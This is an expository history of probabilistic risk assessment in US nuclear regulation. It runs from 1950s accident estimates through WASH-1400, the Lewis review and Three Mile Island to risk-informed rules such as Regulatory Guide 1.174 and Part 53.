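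How close the reactor came to core damage is debatable. In its 2013 account, the NRC says that "only creative action by plant operators" prevented it. The earlier NRC record lists other sources of water the operators could have used, including pumps at Unit 2 and a cooling system that needed a short piece of pipe stored nearby. Its analysts drew an event tree of the fire and marked several branches as leading "perhaps" to severe core damage. Both accounts suggest that the fire defeated most of the protection the designers had planned, and that the outcome then depended on improvisation, which is hard to assign a probability in an event tree.

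The deterministic rules also covered fire. Since 1971, one of the AEC's criteria had required designers to minimize the probability and effects of fires and to use noncombustible materials wherever practical. The NRC issued detailed fire protection guidelines in 1976 and a regulation in 1980. In *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum (2016) treats the fire as evidence of a weakness in defense in depth, because a common cause can defeat several barriers. Common causes are therefore a problem for both deterministic and risk-informed regulation.

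### Estimates from 1953 to 1965

Engineers wanted to estimate the probability of accidents long before they had fault trees. In 1953 General Electric's statistics director at Hanford wrote a memorandum called "The Evaluation of Probability of Disaster", which set out much the same idea that modern PRA is based on. The director reasoned that a disaster would come at the end of a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, and that staff could study each link separately and combine the results.

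General Electric concluded within eight months that it could not get realistic figures. Bartel reports that its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure and had recorded their failure data in a form poorly suited to statistical analysis. The statisticians and reactor engineers did not know each other's fields. Wellock also blames limited operating experience and computing power. The company kept studying component reliability, but in 1964 its staff admitted that they still had no working model.

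The AEC's study *WASH-740*, which Brookhaven National Laboratory produced in 1957, stated the consequences of reactor accidents with much more confidence than their probabilities. Congress had asked for it while preparing a law on compensation for such accidents. In the study's worst case, the reactor would lose its coolant, the emergency cooling and containment would also fail, and the accident would kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage.

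WASH-740 relied on expert opinion about the likelihood of a major reactor accident because there was no method for calculating it. Some experts refused to give a number because doing so would suggest that the probability could be estimated. The AEC settled on "exceedingly low", about one in a million per reactor-year, and conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude". Opponents of nuclear power used the study's estimated death toll effectively, and a survey of expert opinion did little to counter it.

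In 1964 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for an update, expecting newer safety systems to produce a better result. Frank Pittman, who ran reactor research at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had warned that applying the same methods to larger reactors might produce a worse result, and it did. The AEC then hired a California company, Planning Research Corporation, to put the consequences in context by estimating their probabilities.

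Wellock describes two estimates by the company. The first used the limited operating record and put the likelihood of a major accident at no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would still allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. The second combined judgment, failure data and diagrams of the plant's systems, and gave figures between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. At 10⁻⁸ a reactor would have one accident in 100 million years, and at 10⁻¹⁶ it would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe between accidents. (The comparison with the age of the universe is Bartel's, but the booklet misprints the exponent as 10⁻⁶.)

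AEC staff judged the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update. According to Bartel, the agency understood that the large error came from the difficulty of estimating common-cause accidents. For example, eight safeguards that each fail once in 100 attempts would all fail together with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ if their failures were independent, but no real set of eight safeguards is likely to be that independent.

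Bell Labs devised fault trees in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme, and reactor engineers soon adopted them. The trees made it easier to see how a system could fail, but the failures could still depend on one another. NASA also adopted fault trees in the 1960s but began to move away from them because the results were so uncertain.

In 1969, Epler started a dispute over accidents in which control rods fail to stop the chain reaction. General Electric put the chance of such an accident below one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called the estimate "nonsense" and complained to his superiors of "fake probabilities". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the chance between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

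During this dispute the AEC's staff wrote down for the first time an informal goal that the probability of a major accident should be no more than one in a million, with any single kind of accident accounting for no more than a tenth of that. Nobody could have checked the smaller figure against experience, because if it is a yearly frequency, even a fleet of 1,000 reactors would have such an accident only about once in 10,000 years.

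### Uncertain inputs and missing accidents

Hanauer was not convinced that probability analysis was ready for reactors. He doubted that analysts had considered every way a plant could fail, that their models matched real failures, and that they had enough data on failure rates. Current NRC guidance divides uncertainty in almost the same way, into completeness, model and parameter uncertainty. Hanauer still helped start the AEC's first full PRA in 1972, reasoning that its analysts might have to "learn by trying".

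Uncertainty about parameters, the numbers that go into the calculation, is the easier kind to handle because the analyst knows which numbers are in doubt. Kaplan and Garrick dealt with it by using "frequency" for how often an event would occur if the same plant ran for millions of years, and "probability" for a degree of confidence about something, including a frequency. An analyst can therefore be 90 percent confident that core damage happens less often than some stated rate. More data will reduce the uncertainty about the rate, but the date of the next accident would still be a matter of chance even if the rate were known perfectly.

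Siu and colleagues give an example in which the core damage frequency has a 90 percent chance of lying between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ a year. They assume a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve when drawn on a logarithmic scale. The median is 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, but the mean is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ because the high values pull it up. A single published number means little unless the analyst states whether it is the median or the mean.

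Incompleteness, as when the bridge engineer forgot about barges, is harder to handle because the range around the final result does not widen to allow for an accident that nobody listed. *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976), a review that Hanauer chaired, noted that many things evident after the fire "were not evident previously".

Analysts developed detailed fire models for PRAs only after the Browns Ferry fire. Another gap became clear around 1990, when a French study found that core damage could in some conditions be about as frequent at low power or during a shutdown as at full power. The NRC then funded similar studies of two American plants. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that listing thousands of accident sequences makes a PRA less incomplete but doesn't make it complete.

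Kaplan and Garrick took up the objection directly. They imagined a critic who is not worried about the scenarios on the list and cares only about the ones nobody thought of. They proposed adding one more line to the list, called "other", and estimating its frequency like any other. The evidence is that no such accident has happened so far, and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into an estimate. If f is the frequency of unlisted accidents and T is the number of reactor-years without one, the theorem gives:

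revised probability of f ∝ initial probability of f × e^(−fT)

Suppose T is 1,000 reactor-years and the analyst begins by treating all values of f as equally likely. The analyst can then be 95 percent confident that f is below about 3 × 10⁻³ a year. This is more than 100 times the frequency of core damage in the generator example, so a clean record of that length can't show that unlisted accidents are rarer than listed ones. A much lower figure would have to come from the initial probabilities, which means relying on judgment.

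The evidence is also odd. Kaplan and Garrick count zero unlisted accidents at every plant because analysts would have added any that occurred to the list. Under that rule, the count stays at zero no matter how many surprises there have been. After Browns Ferry, an analyst could add cable fires to the list and still record zero accidents under "other". It would be more informative to count how often serious accidents have involved something that earlier analysts left out.

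Their other reply to the critic is more persuasive. Whatever people build instead of a reactor will also have accidents that nobody has listed, so an incomplete list alone is not a reason to reject reactors. But the omissions may not be equally large for both, and they are presumably larger for the technology that people have used for less time.

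## The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The AEC began its first full PRA in 1972 and circulated a draft in August 1974. The newly created NRC published the final version in October 1975. Most people call the study WASH-1400, its report number, or the Rasmussen Report, after its director, Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor of nuclear engineering. Less than four years after the final version, its critics and defenders could compare it with an actual accident, at Three Mile Island.

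### A study meant to reassure

The AEC's motives were largely political. It wanted an answer to WASH-740, its 1957 study of accident consequences, whose unpublished 1965 update had a worst case of perhaps 45,000 deaths. In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the update. The AEC refused but promised him a new study. According to Wellock, the AEC planned to give the study a few staff members and a budget of about $200,000, and the regulatory staff were too busy with licence applications to make any progress.

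Pressure for the Reactor Safety Study grew in 1971, when a federal court ordered the AEC to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental reviews. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which feared losing its control over nuclear policy, also pressed for the study.

AEC leaders disagreed about what they wanted from the Reactor Safety Study. The general manager hoped it would "bury WASH-740". James Ramey, an influential commissioner who remembered the failed estimates of 1965, did not want Rasmussen to study consequences until he had convincing probabilities. "If it shows just one human life," Ramey said, "I'm against it." Ramey also added a section comparing nuclear accidents with everyday risks such as car and air travel. Saul Levine, the AEC official who ran the study day to day, was more interested in helping regulators settle technical disputes, such as the one over control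 rods that fail to stop the chain reaction.

In May 1973 the commissioners agreed that the study should cover both probabilities and consequences. Rasmussen had just given them a rough estimate that the probability of a core melt with serious health effects was one in a million. Wellock describes the estimate as based more on judgment than method, because Rasmussen had not yet done much work with fault trees. The AEC therefore expected a particular answer before the team had done most of the calculations, and the team's answer was quite different.

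### Two plants and sixty people

According to its executive summary, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took 60 people, 70 person-years and about $4 million. The team analyzed two plants in detail. Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania has boiling-water reactors, in which water boils inside the reactor vessel and the steam drives a turbine. Surry in Virginia has pressurized-water reactors, which keep the water under enough pressure to stay liquid and pump it through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water.

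The team combined fault trees for the safety systems with event trees for losses of cooling water and for transients, which are disturbances that require the reactor to shut down. Wellock considers this combination the study's main innovation. Where reactors had too little operating history, the analysts used failure rates from other industries or relied on engineers' judgment. They also modelled how much radioactive material would escape, how it would spread and whom it would harm, and extended the results to the 100 reactors they expected to be running by about 1980.

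The draft put the chance of a core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor-year, about 60 times the figure Rasmussen had given the commissioners. The final report gave about one in 20,000. The team put the uncertainty in its probabilities at a factor of 5 either way, which gives a range from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000. For 100 reactors, the central estimate means one core melt every 200 years on average, with a range of 40 to 1,000 years.

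The team estimated much milder consequences than WASH-740 had, because it expected most core melts to harm few people. The executive summary put a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion, compared with one in 4,000 for a car accident.

The Reactor Safety Study also found that small pipe breaks contributed more to the risk than a break in the largest pipe, which had received most of engineers' and regulators' attention under the design-basis approach. A large break empties the reactor quickly but also lowers the pressure, so powerful low-pressure pumps can flood the core. After a small break the pressure stays high, and the reactor depends on high-pressure pumps that deliver much less water. Small breaks also give operators more time to act, but this helps only if they understand what is happening.

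Other large contributors to risk were human error, common-cause failures, and station blackout, in which a plant loses both the grid and its own emergency generators. All of these were already known to be possible. The study added an estimate of how much each one mattered compared with a large pipe break.

### The Lewis review

Reviewers sent about 90 letters of comment on the draft, according to the preface the NRC published with the final report. The arguments continued after the report came out. In March 1977 Representative Morris Udall, whose committee was holding hearings on the study, complained to the NRC that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. He wanted an independent group to write a new summary, but the NRC's chairman, Marcus Rowden, instead offered a technical review of the whole study.

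The NRC chose seven reviewers under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some had criticized the study, some had defended it, and others had not been involved. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the study's combination of fault trees and event trees sound and urged the NRC to use it more widely and more quickly in setting priorities for research, inspection and new rules. They pointed out that the study had already led to one improvement. The largest contributor to the risk of a core melt at the pressurized-water plant was a problem with check valves, which let water flow in only one direction, and by 1978 the problem had been dealt with at the reactors that had it.

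One member, Frank von Hippel, was less confident and doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to show that core melts were much rarer than operating experience had already established.

The group thought much less of the study's numbers. It could not tell whether the estimated frequency of core melts was too high or too low, but it was sure the uncertainty was larger than a factor of 5. It had no time to work out a better range.

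Its main example was the calculation for three neighbouring control rods that fail to enter the core of a boiling-water reactor. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, all three fail together with a probability of 10⁻¹². If one rod failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all three, the probability is 10⁻⁶. Rasmussen's team could not say where between these figures the truth lay, so it multiplied them and took the square root:

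√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower figure leaves out common causes, yet using it makes the result a thousand times smaller than the upper figure. An ordinary average of the two is 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times the team's result. Lewis's group would have preferred the team to give a range and carry it through the rest of the calculation.

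NRC staff later used a simpler method to estimate the chance of a failed shutdown. They counted one failure, the defective relays in West Germany, in 659 reactor-years, or about 1.5 × 10⁻³ a year. If operators test the shutdown system every month, a fault goes unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the system is out of action about 6 × 10⁻⁵ of the time. This is four to five times the failure probability in WASH-1400. If one failure is enough to judge by, the study's estimate was closer than its method gave readers reason to expect, but they could not have known that from the calculation.

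The review gave several other reasons to think the stated range was too narrow. The team had extended its results from two reactors to about a hundred without adding uncertainty for the differences between them. For example, an automatic pump shutoff at Peach Bottom made a core melt after a failed shutdown ten times less likely, but many boiling-water reactors in 1975 lacked one. Some of the failure data were also very sparse, and the team had occasionally derived a whole probability distribution from a few observations.

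An appendix on the Browns Ferry fire shows how a calculation can go wrong even when the data are correct. The last four relief valves failed five and a half hours into the fire because the operators had used up the compressed air in the valves' shared tank. The team instead treated the failure as a random event with an average wait of five and a half hours, and calculated a 63 percent chance that the valves would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues compared this to a car that goes 250 miles on a full tank. By the team's reasoning, the car would have roughly a one-in-seven chance of going 500 miles on its next tank.

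They were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added as little risk as the study claimed. For earthquakes, the team assumed that at least two safety systems would have to fail before the core melted. It estimated the chance of this with the same square-root method, even though an earthquake shakes the whole plant at once. It also forgot to account for the number of different pairs of systems that could fail.

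Other errors probably made the estimate too high. The team gave operators little credit for improvising, as the operators at Browns Ferry had done, and often used the pessimistic assumptions that regulators preferred. The reviewers had no good way to weigh these errors against the ones that made the estimate too low.

The group was divided on whether the study had missed any accidents. Analysts had recalculated several accident sequences since 1975 but had found none that would double or triple the estimated risk. Some members still had what the report calls a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up.

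They were more united about the executive summary, which they thought had a "soothing tone" and understated the uncertainties. Its charts of deaths from nuclear and other accidents counted only people who would die soon after a reactor accident, not those who would die later from cancer. Reviewers of the draft had repeatedly asked the team to label these deaths "early fatalities", but the team kept "fatalities" in the final charts and put the explanation in a footnote.

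The rest of the study was very hard to check. It was nearly a foot thick, and the group compared following a calculation through the appendices to searching for the verb in a German sentence. Outside experts could have corrected many of the errors if they had been able to find them.

Lewis and colleagues also criticized the NRC. It had known since 1975 that transients, small breaks and human errors were important contributors to risk, but they said its research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect this. Their report came out in September 1978, six months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

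### The NRC withdraws its endorsement

The commissioners accepted the review's findings. In January 1979 they withdrew their endorsement of the executive summary, agreed that the peer review had been inadequate, and warned against uncritical use of the study's absolute risk figures. They did not reject the whole study, and they acknowledged in their statement that it offered important insights. Newspapers were less careful with this distinction, and *The Washington Post* ran the headline "'75 Report on Reactor Safety Is Called Unreliable by NRC".

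Tom Murley, an official who had helped set up the study, recalled that the decision had "a chilling effect on the staff" (*The Reactor Safety Study*, an NRC history page). The reviewers had recommended nearly the opposite. They wanted the NRC to trust the study's absolute numbers less but to make much more use of its findings about the relative importance of different accidents.

### The accident of 28 March 1979

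Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was a pressurized-water reactor. At about 4 am, a fault in the equipment that purified the water for its steam generators stopped the pumps supplying that water. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds, leaving only decay heat to remove.

Backup pumps should then have supplied water to the steam generators, but workers had left valves closed after maintenance and none got through. An operator found the valves closed and opened them about eight minutes later. By then, pressure had risen in the water around the core, and a relief valve had opened to let some of that water out.

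The relief valve should have closed when the pressure dropped. It stuck open, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. This was a small loss-of-coolant accident, although the water escaped through a valve instead of a broken pipe. A light in the control room misled the operators, because it showed only that the valve had received a signal to close.

High-pressure emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the core and relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls system pressure. That level was rising because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into the tank. The operators concluded that the system had too much water and sharply reduced the emergency flow.

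The four main coolant pumps kept a mixture of water and steam moving through the core for a while, but the steam made them vibrate. Operators turned off two of them at 5:13 am and the other two about half an hour later. The water level then fell below the top of the fuel, which overheated and began to melt.

At about 6:20 am someone closed another valve in the same line and stopped the leak, but the operators did not restore steady cooling until that evening. The molten fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel, and the public received only small doses of radiation. The emergency pumps would probably have prevented the damage if the operators had left them running.

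### How much the study got right

The accident restored the study's reputation. Wellock writes that the study had "prophetically" identified the safety weaknesses behind the accident, and the NRC history page makes a similar argument. This view has considerable support, because Rasmussen's team had said that small losses of coolant and operator error were significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and the accident combined the two.

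Bartel points out, however, that the team's analysis of Surry contained no sequence like this one, in which operators misread an instrument and turned off pumps they needed. Analysts can allow for a safety system failing, but it's much harder to list all the ways people might stop one that is working. Lewis and colleagues had warned that operators could make an accident much worse in ways that were "intrinsically hard to analyze".

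Three Mile Island also had a different design from Surry. Westinghouse built the reactors at Surry, while Babcock & Wilcox built the one at Three Mile Island and used a different type of steam generator. Bartel concludes that the accident sequences at the two plants are not directly comparable.

Bartel gives the study too much credit for predicting that the damage would be contained. According to the NRC's executive summary, the containment would eventually fail after a core melt, probably because the molten fuel would melt through the concrete floor, and the soil below would trap most of the radioactive material. At Three Mile Island, the fuel never left the vessel. The team was right that a core melt could do little harm to the public, but partly for the wrong reason.

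The accident did even less to confirm the estimated frequency. Large American power reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years by the time of the Lewis review, so 400 is a reasonable estimate for March 1979. If core melts happened once in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in 400 would be about 2 percent. At one in 4,000, the top of the team's range, it would be about 10 percent. One accident isn't enough to show that the estimate was wrong, but it gave no reason to trust the estimate more.

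Two official inquiries examined why the industry and its regulator had been so poorly prepared. President Carter's commission, chaired by John Kemeny, reported in October 1979. It criticized the preoccupation with large pipe breaks and the belief that a plant able to survive them would also cope with anything smaller. Large breaks happen so fast that automatic equipment has to deal with them, but controlling a small one may depend on people working out what is wrong. The commission called for more studies of the probability and consequences of accidents, including small breaks, multiple failures and human error.

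The Kemeny commission also described an earlier, similar incident at Davis-Besse, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. In September 1977 a relief valve there stuck open, the pressurizer level rose, and operators cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power, and the operators stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated, but neither told operators at other plants what to do in the same situation. A year after the incident, Lewis and colleagues wrote that any early signs of an accident that the Reactor Safety Study had missed had "so far escaped recognition", with the possible exception of Browns Ferry.

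The NRC hired Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, to lead the other inquiry, which reported in January 1980. His group concluded that the design-basis accidents did not adequately cover the accidents most likely to cause harm. It recommended that the NRC rely much more on quantitative risk analysis when reviewing reactor designs, and concentrate on the accident sequences that contributed most to the risk.

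Both inquiries therefore supported the Lewis group's earlier recommendation to use PRA to find and rank a plant's weaknesses. A ranking can be right even when the absolute numbers are poor. If an analyst makes every failure rate three times too low, the estimated total risk will be far too low, but small breaks may still rank above large ones. Rankings are less reliable when the errors are uneven. WASH-1400 ranked fires and earthquakes near the bottom, and the Lewis group had good reason to doubt that placement.

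Budnitz, who had been a member of that group, called the study "a tour de force" in 2015. He thought its accident frequencies were "more or less right" and said it had captured all the important sequences. He blamed its mistakes mostly on a lack of data and experiments.

His verdict on completeness is hard to accept in full. *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), the NRC's assessment of five plants including Surry and Peach Bottom, lists several kinds of failure that analysts had recognized less well in 1975. One is a leak through the seals of the main coolant pumps, which can start when a station blackout cuts off the seals' cooling. The 1975 team had identified both blackouts and small leaks as serious risks but had paid less attention to the possibility that a blackout could cause a leak.

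## Risk-informed regulation

After Three Mile Island, the NRC kept its deterministic rules but expanded its use of calculated probabilities in decisions, one application at a time, over the next four decades.

| Year | Step | What calculated risk could decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Final WASH-1400 study | Nothing directly |
| 1979 | NRC withdraws its endorsement of the study's summary; Three Mile Island accident | Nothing directly, though inquiries urge wider use |
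| 1986 | Safety goals | Whether a new requirement for all plants is worth proposing |
| 1988 | Station blackout rule | Which event to add to the deterministic rules |
| 1995 | Policy statement on PRA | Part of any regulatory decision, alongside deterministic criteria |
| 1998 | Regulatory Guide 1.174 | Whether an owner may change the terms of its licence, if the change also passes other tests |
| 2004 | Regulatory Guide 1.200 | Nothing new, but it sets out how good a PRA must be |
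| April 2026 | Part 53 | Much of the safety case, for applicants who choose this route |
| July and September 2026 | Proposed revisions | Which events count as design-basis events, and which changes an owner can make alone |

### The 0.1 percent test

In the 1950s the AEC promised to protect the public from "undue risk" without giving a number. The NRC tried out safety goals in 1983, evaluated them and adopted a final version in August 1986. Their general aim was that living near a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to a person's life and health.

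Two numerical tests define "significant". A neighbour's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents that Americans face. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

In the 1980s about one American in 2,000 died in an accident each year, so the first test allows a yearly risk of 0.1 percent of that, or about one in 2 million (5 × 10⁻⁷). About one in 500 died of cancer each year, so the second allows about 2 × 10⁻⁶. The choice of 0.1 percent was a judgment about what the public should accept, which no PRA could have settled. Many industry commenters had asked for 1 percent, which would have allowed ten times the risk.

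Checking a plant against these tests requires a Level 3 PRA, which models weather and evacuation. The NRC therefore uses two simpler measures, core damage frequency as a proxy for the cancer risk and large early release frequency as a proxy for the risk of prompt death. Large early release frequency is the frequency of accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can get away.

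The benchmarks are 10⁻⁴ a year for core damage and 10⁻⁵ a year for a large early release. A plant at the large-release benchmark meets the prompt-death test if a neighbour's chance of being killed by such a release is below 5 percent, because 10⁻⁵ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁷. For a plant at the core-damage benchmark, the corresponding limit on the chance of a fatal cancer after core damage is 2 percent.

The 1986 statement also proposed that a large release should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. NRC staff could not find a workable definition of "large" and gave up on the guideline in the 1990s. By the time of the NRC's *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement* (1998), the staff had listed issues suggesting that the goals needed revising.

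The NRC said the goals were "not a regulation", so an owner whose plant missed them broke no rule. They mainly influenced how the agency decided whether a proposed new requirement was worth its cost. They also leave out harm to the environment and to workers. An accident that emptied several towns but killed nobody would barely count under the prompt-death test, and the radiation from Fukushima in 2011 came close to having that effect.

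### A deterministic rule with a probabilistic origin

A plant could meet the single failure criterion and still have no way to cope if the grid and both emergency generators failed. WASH-1400 had drawn attention to this event, called a station blackout, but Bartel notes that the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988.

The station blackout rule is deterministic. Each plant must be able to keep its core cooled for a fixed time, commonly four or eight hours, without alternating current from the grid or its emergency generators. An inspector doesn't need to calculate how often failures occur to check whether the batteries and steam-driven pumps will last that long. The NRC and the owner consider likelihood earlier, when they settle the number of hours. That number depends on how many emergency generators the plant has, how reliable they are, how often the local grid is likely to fail, and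 how long repairs would probably take.

In the earlier generator example, a blackout contributed 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ a year to the core damage frequency, given a one in ten chance that power would not return in time. If longer-lasting batteries halved that chance, the contribution would fall to about 9 × 10⁻⁶. The NRC could use the PRA to see that requiring longer coping times was worthwhile, and enforcing the requirement did not depend on the PRA being accurate.

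### The 1995 policy statement

In August 1995 the commissioners adopted a general policy on PRA, whose text appears in the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). They wanted more use of PRA "in all regulatory matters", as far as the methods and data supported it, and in a way that complemented the deterministic approach and defense in depth. They also wanted analyses to be realistic and supporting data to be public.

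Under the policy, the commissioners asked staff to use PRA to remove unnecessary conservatism and, where appropriate, to support new requirements. Adding requirements for existing plants was harder than relaxing them, because the NRC's backfitting rule usually requires staff to show that the safety gain is substantial and worth the cost. Once the NRC had defined a small increase in risk, an owner seeking relief had only to show that the added risk met that definition.

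### Two requests under Regulatory Guide 1.174

In July 1998 the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers changes to a plant's licensing basis, the set of requirements and commitments under which it runs. A regulatory guide describes a method that NRC staff will accept, but it is not binding, and a plant's owner may propose another method. The original guide, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (1998), was one of several projects that followed from the 1995 policy. Others included directing inspectors to the equipment that mattered most to risk and reassessing plants with relatively high core damage frequencies.

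The limits below are from the third revision, of January 2018.

| Calculated increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | NRC response |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Considers the request, even if the owner has not calculated the plant's total |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Considers it only if the owner can reasonably show that the total is below 10⁻⁴ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Does not normally consider it |

Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year and the two emergency generators from the earlier example, each out for maintenance a little over four days a year. The owner wants to do more of this work while the reactor is running. Raising the allowance to about eight days per generator would add roughly 3 × 10⁻⁶ a year to the core damage frequency, because it becomes more likely that the grid and one generator will fail while the other generator is being serviced. This increase is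 in the middle band, so the NRC looks at the new total of 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. That is below 10⁻⁴, so the request can go forward.

The owner then asks for about 20 days per generator instead, which would add 2 × 10⁻⁵. The total would be 6 × 10⁻⁵, still below 10⁻⁴, but the NRC would not normally consider the request because the increase alone is too large. A plant that started at 9 × 10⁻⁵ could still get approval for the smaller change, even though it would end up riskier than the plant whose larger change was refused. The guide limits both how risky a plant becomes and how far its owner can move from a design the NRC has already accepted.

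Because an owner might try to get the 20 days in several small steps, NRC staff are supposed to track the cumulative effect of changes. Owners may bundle related changes, but they may not offset a higher risk from fairly common events with a lower risk from rare ones, such as earthquakes.

The first request could still be rejected because of risks the example leaves out. The guide's limits apply to the plant's whole risk, including fires, earthquakes and periods of shutdown. If the figure of 4 × 10⁻⁵ covered only equipment failures at full power, and fires added another 7 × 10⁻⁵, the total would be above 10⁻⁴ before the owner changed anything. An owner may leave a hazard out of the calculation only if they show that it wouldn't affect the decision.

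The owner must also meet a second set of limits, ten times lower, for large early releases. An increase in their frequency of between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ is allowed only if the total frequency is below 10⁻⁵, and the NRC would not normally consider a larger increase. If half of the extra accidents in the first request led to a large early release, the frequency of these releases would rise by 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and the request would fail.

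### Defense in depth and safety margins

A change that passes both sets of limits meets only one of the guide's five principles. The other four require it to comply with current regulations unless the owner asks for an exemption, remain consistent with defense in depth, keep sufficient safety margins, and come with a plan for monitoring its effects.

For defense in depth, the owner works through seven considerations. These include whether the plant would still reasonably balance preventing accidents, containing them and protecting the people nearby, and whether equipment remains redundant, independent and diverse enough for the demands it is likely to face. While one generator is disassembled, the other has no backup, so the owner has to justify staying in that condition for longer. A temporary generator might help, but the NRC prefers permanent equipment and expects the owner to show that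 it is not relying too heavily on temporary measures.

These tests can identify harm that the risk figures don't capture. Suppose a change would make the containment more likely to leak a day or two after core damage. The change would not affect the core damage frequency, and probably not the large early release frequency either, since people would have had time to leave. But the release would still contaminate land, and the plant would have lost part of an independent layer of protection.

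The safety margin test similarly requires that the owner generally still meet the engineering codes and the acceptance limits in the plant's safety analysis. A change that raised the calculated peak cladding temperature after a large pipe break to 2,250 °F would violate the 2,200 °F limit. A PRA showing that such breaks almost never happen would not by itself exempt the owner from that limit.

The NRC considered a more generous policy that would have let owners drop every measure not strictly needed for adequate protection, but rejected it because of the uncertainties and because new safety issues kept emerging even in a mature industry. The numerical boundaries are also deliberately imprecise, and reviewers examine a request more closely as it approaches one. An increase of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ is not very different from one of 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ because both figures are so uncertain.

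### What makes a PRA good enough

The worked example assumed that the owner's PRA was correct, but the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) collected reasons to doubt that assumption. The calculated accident risks for Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same owner and the same Westinghouse design, originally differed by a factor of about 13. After some recalculation, they differed by a factor of 2. Two similar plants can differ in risk for good reasons, such as the reliability of the local grid, but a gap that shrinks this much on recalculation probably came largely from the analysis. Comparing an owner's initial figure with a limit of 10⁻⁴ means little if the figure can change that much.

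The NRC addressed the problem in 2004 with *Regulatory Guide 1.200*, which it last revised in 2020 (Revision 3). Reviewers judge a PRA on the hazards and operating conditions it covers, its level of detail, whether its technical steps follow accepted practice, and whether it represents the plant as built and run. To judge whether the steps follow accepted practice, the NRC relies largely on a standard written by two engineering societies and on peer review of each PRA.

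How good a PRA must be depends on how much the decision relies on it. A plant owner can use a rougher model for a change that is tiny or that ordinary engineering arguments mostly support. This sensible rule assumes that people can tell a change is tiny before they have a good model of it. The PRA standard also can't supply missing data. It can require analysts to model common-cause failures in an accepted way, but the fraction of failures that share a cause remains uncertain.

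### British targets

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation gives inspectors pairs of numerical targets in its *Safety Assessment Principles*. For the yearly risk that an accident at the site kills a given person off the site, the upper target is one in 10,000 and the lower is one in a million. A new plant should at least meet the upper target. Once a plant meets the lower one, inspectors need not press for further improvement.

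Alongside the targets, British plant owners have a legal duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means taking any further precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Even an owner whose plant is well inside the limits has to explain why it could not reasonably lower the risk further, whereas an American owner in the same position can ask for permission to let the risk rise slightly.

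### Part 53

American reactor rules developed around large plants cooled by ordinary water, and they fit other designs badly. In some proposed reactors the fuel is already liquid, so "core damage" has no obvious meaning. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write an optional set of rules that would suit any technology. The NRC proposed them in October 2024 and received 152 submissions containing 915 comments (NRC, 2026). The commissioners approved the final rule, Part 53, on 25 March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April.

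Companies can still apply under the older Parts 50 and 52. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a commentary by the law firm K&L Gates, explains that PRA mostly supplements the deterministic requirements under those rules, whereas under Part 53 it helps determine which equipment counts as safety equipment and how the company plans for emergencies and security. Applicants propose their own overall measures of risk and the levels their plants should meet. The NRC does not require them to show continuously that a running plant meets those levels.

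Part 53 also drops the single failure criterion. The NRC's *Part 53* justifies this on the grounds that the criterion applies to a component regardless of its importance to risk. A designer might have to duplicate a valve that almost never fails and that the plant hardly needs, while two unreliable pumps could satisfy the criterion in a plant that needs three. Under Part 53, the applicant instead has to show that the whole design is reliable enough, through risk evaluation, defense in depth and performance monitoring.

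The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the applicant knowing how reliable its components are. The AEC adopted the single failure criterion when nobody had good failure data, and a designer of a new kind of reactor may lack it too. Part 53 partly allows for this by letting applicants use another systematic risk evaluation instead of a PRA, or a combination of the two. It also still requires defense in depth, so it is not a risk-based system.

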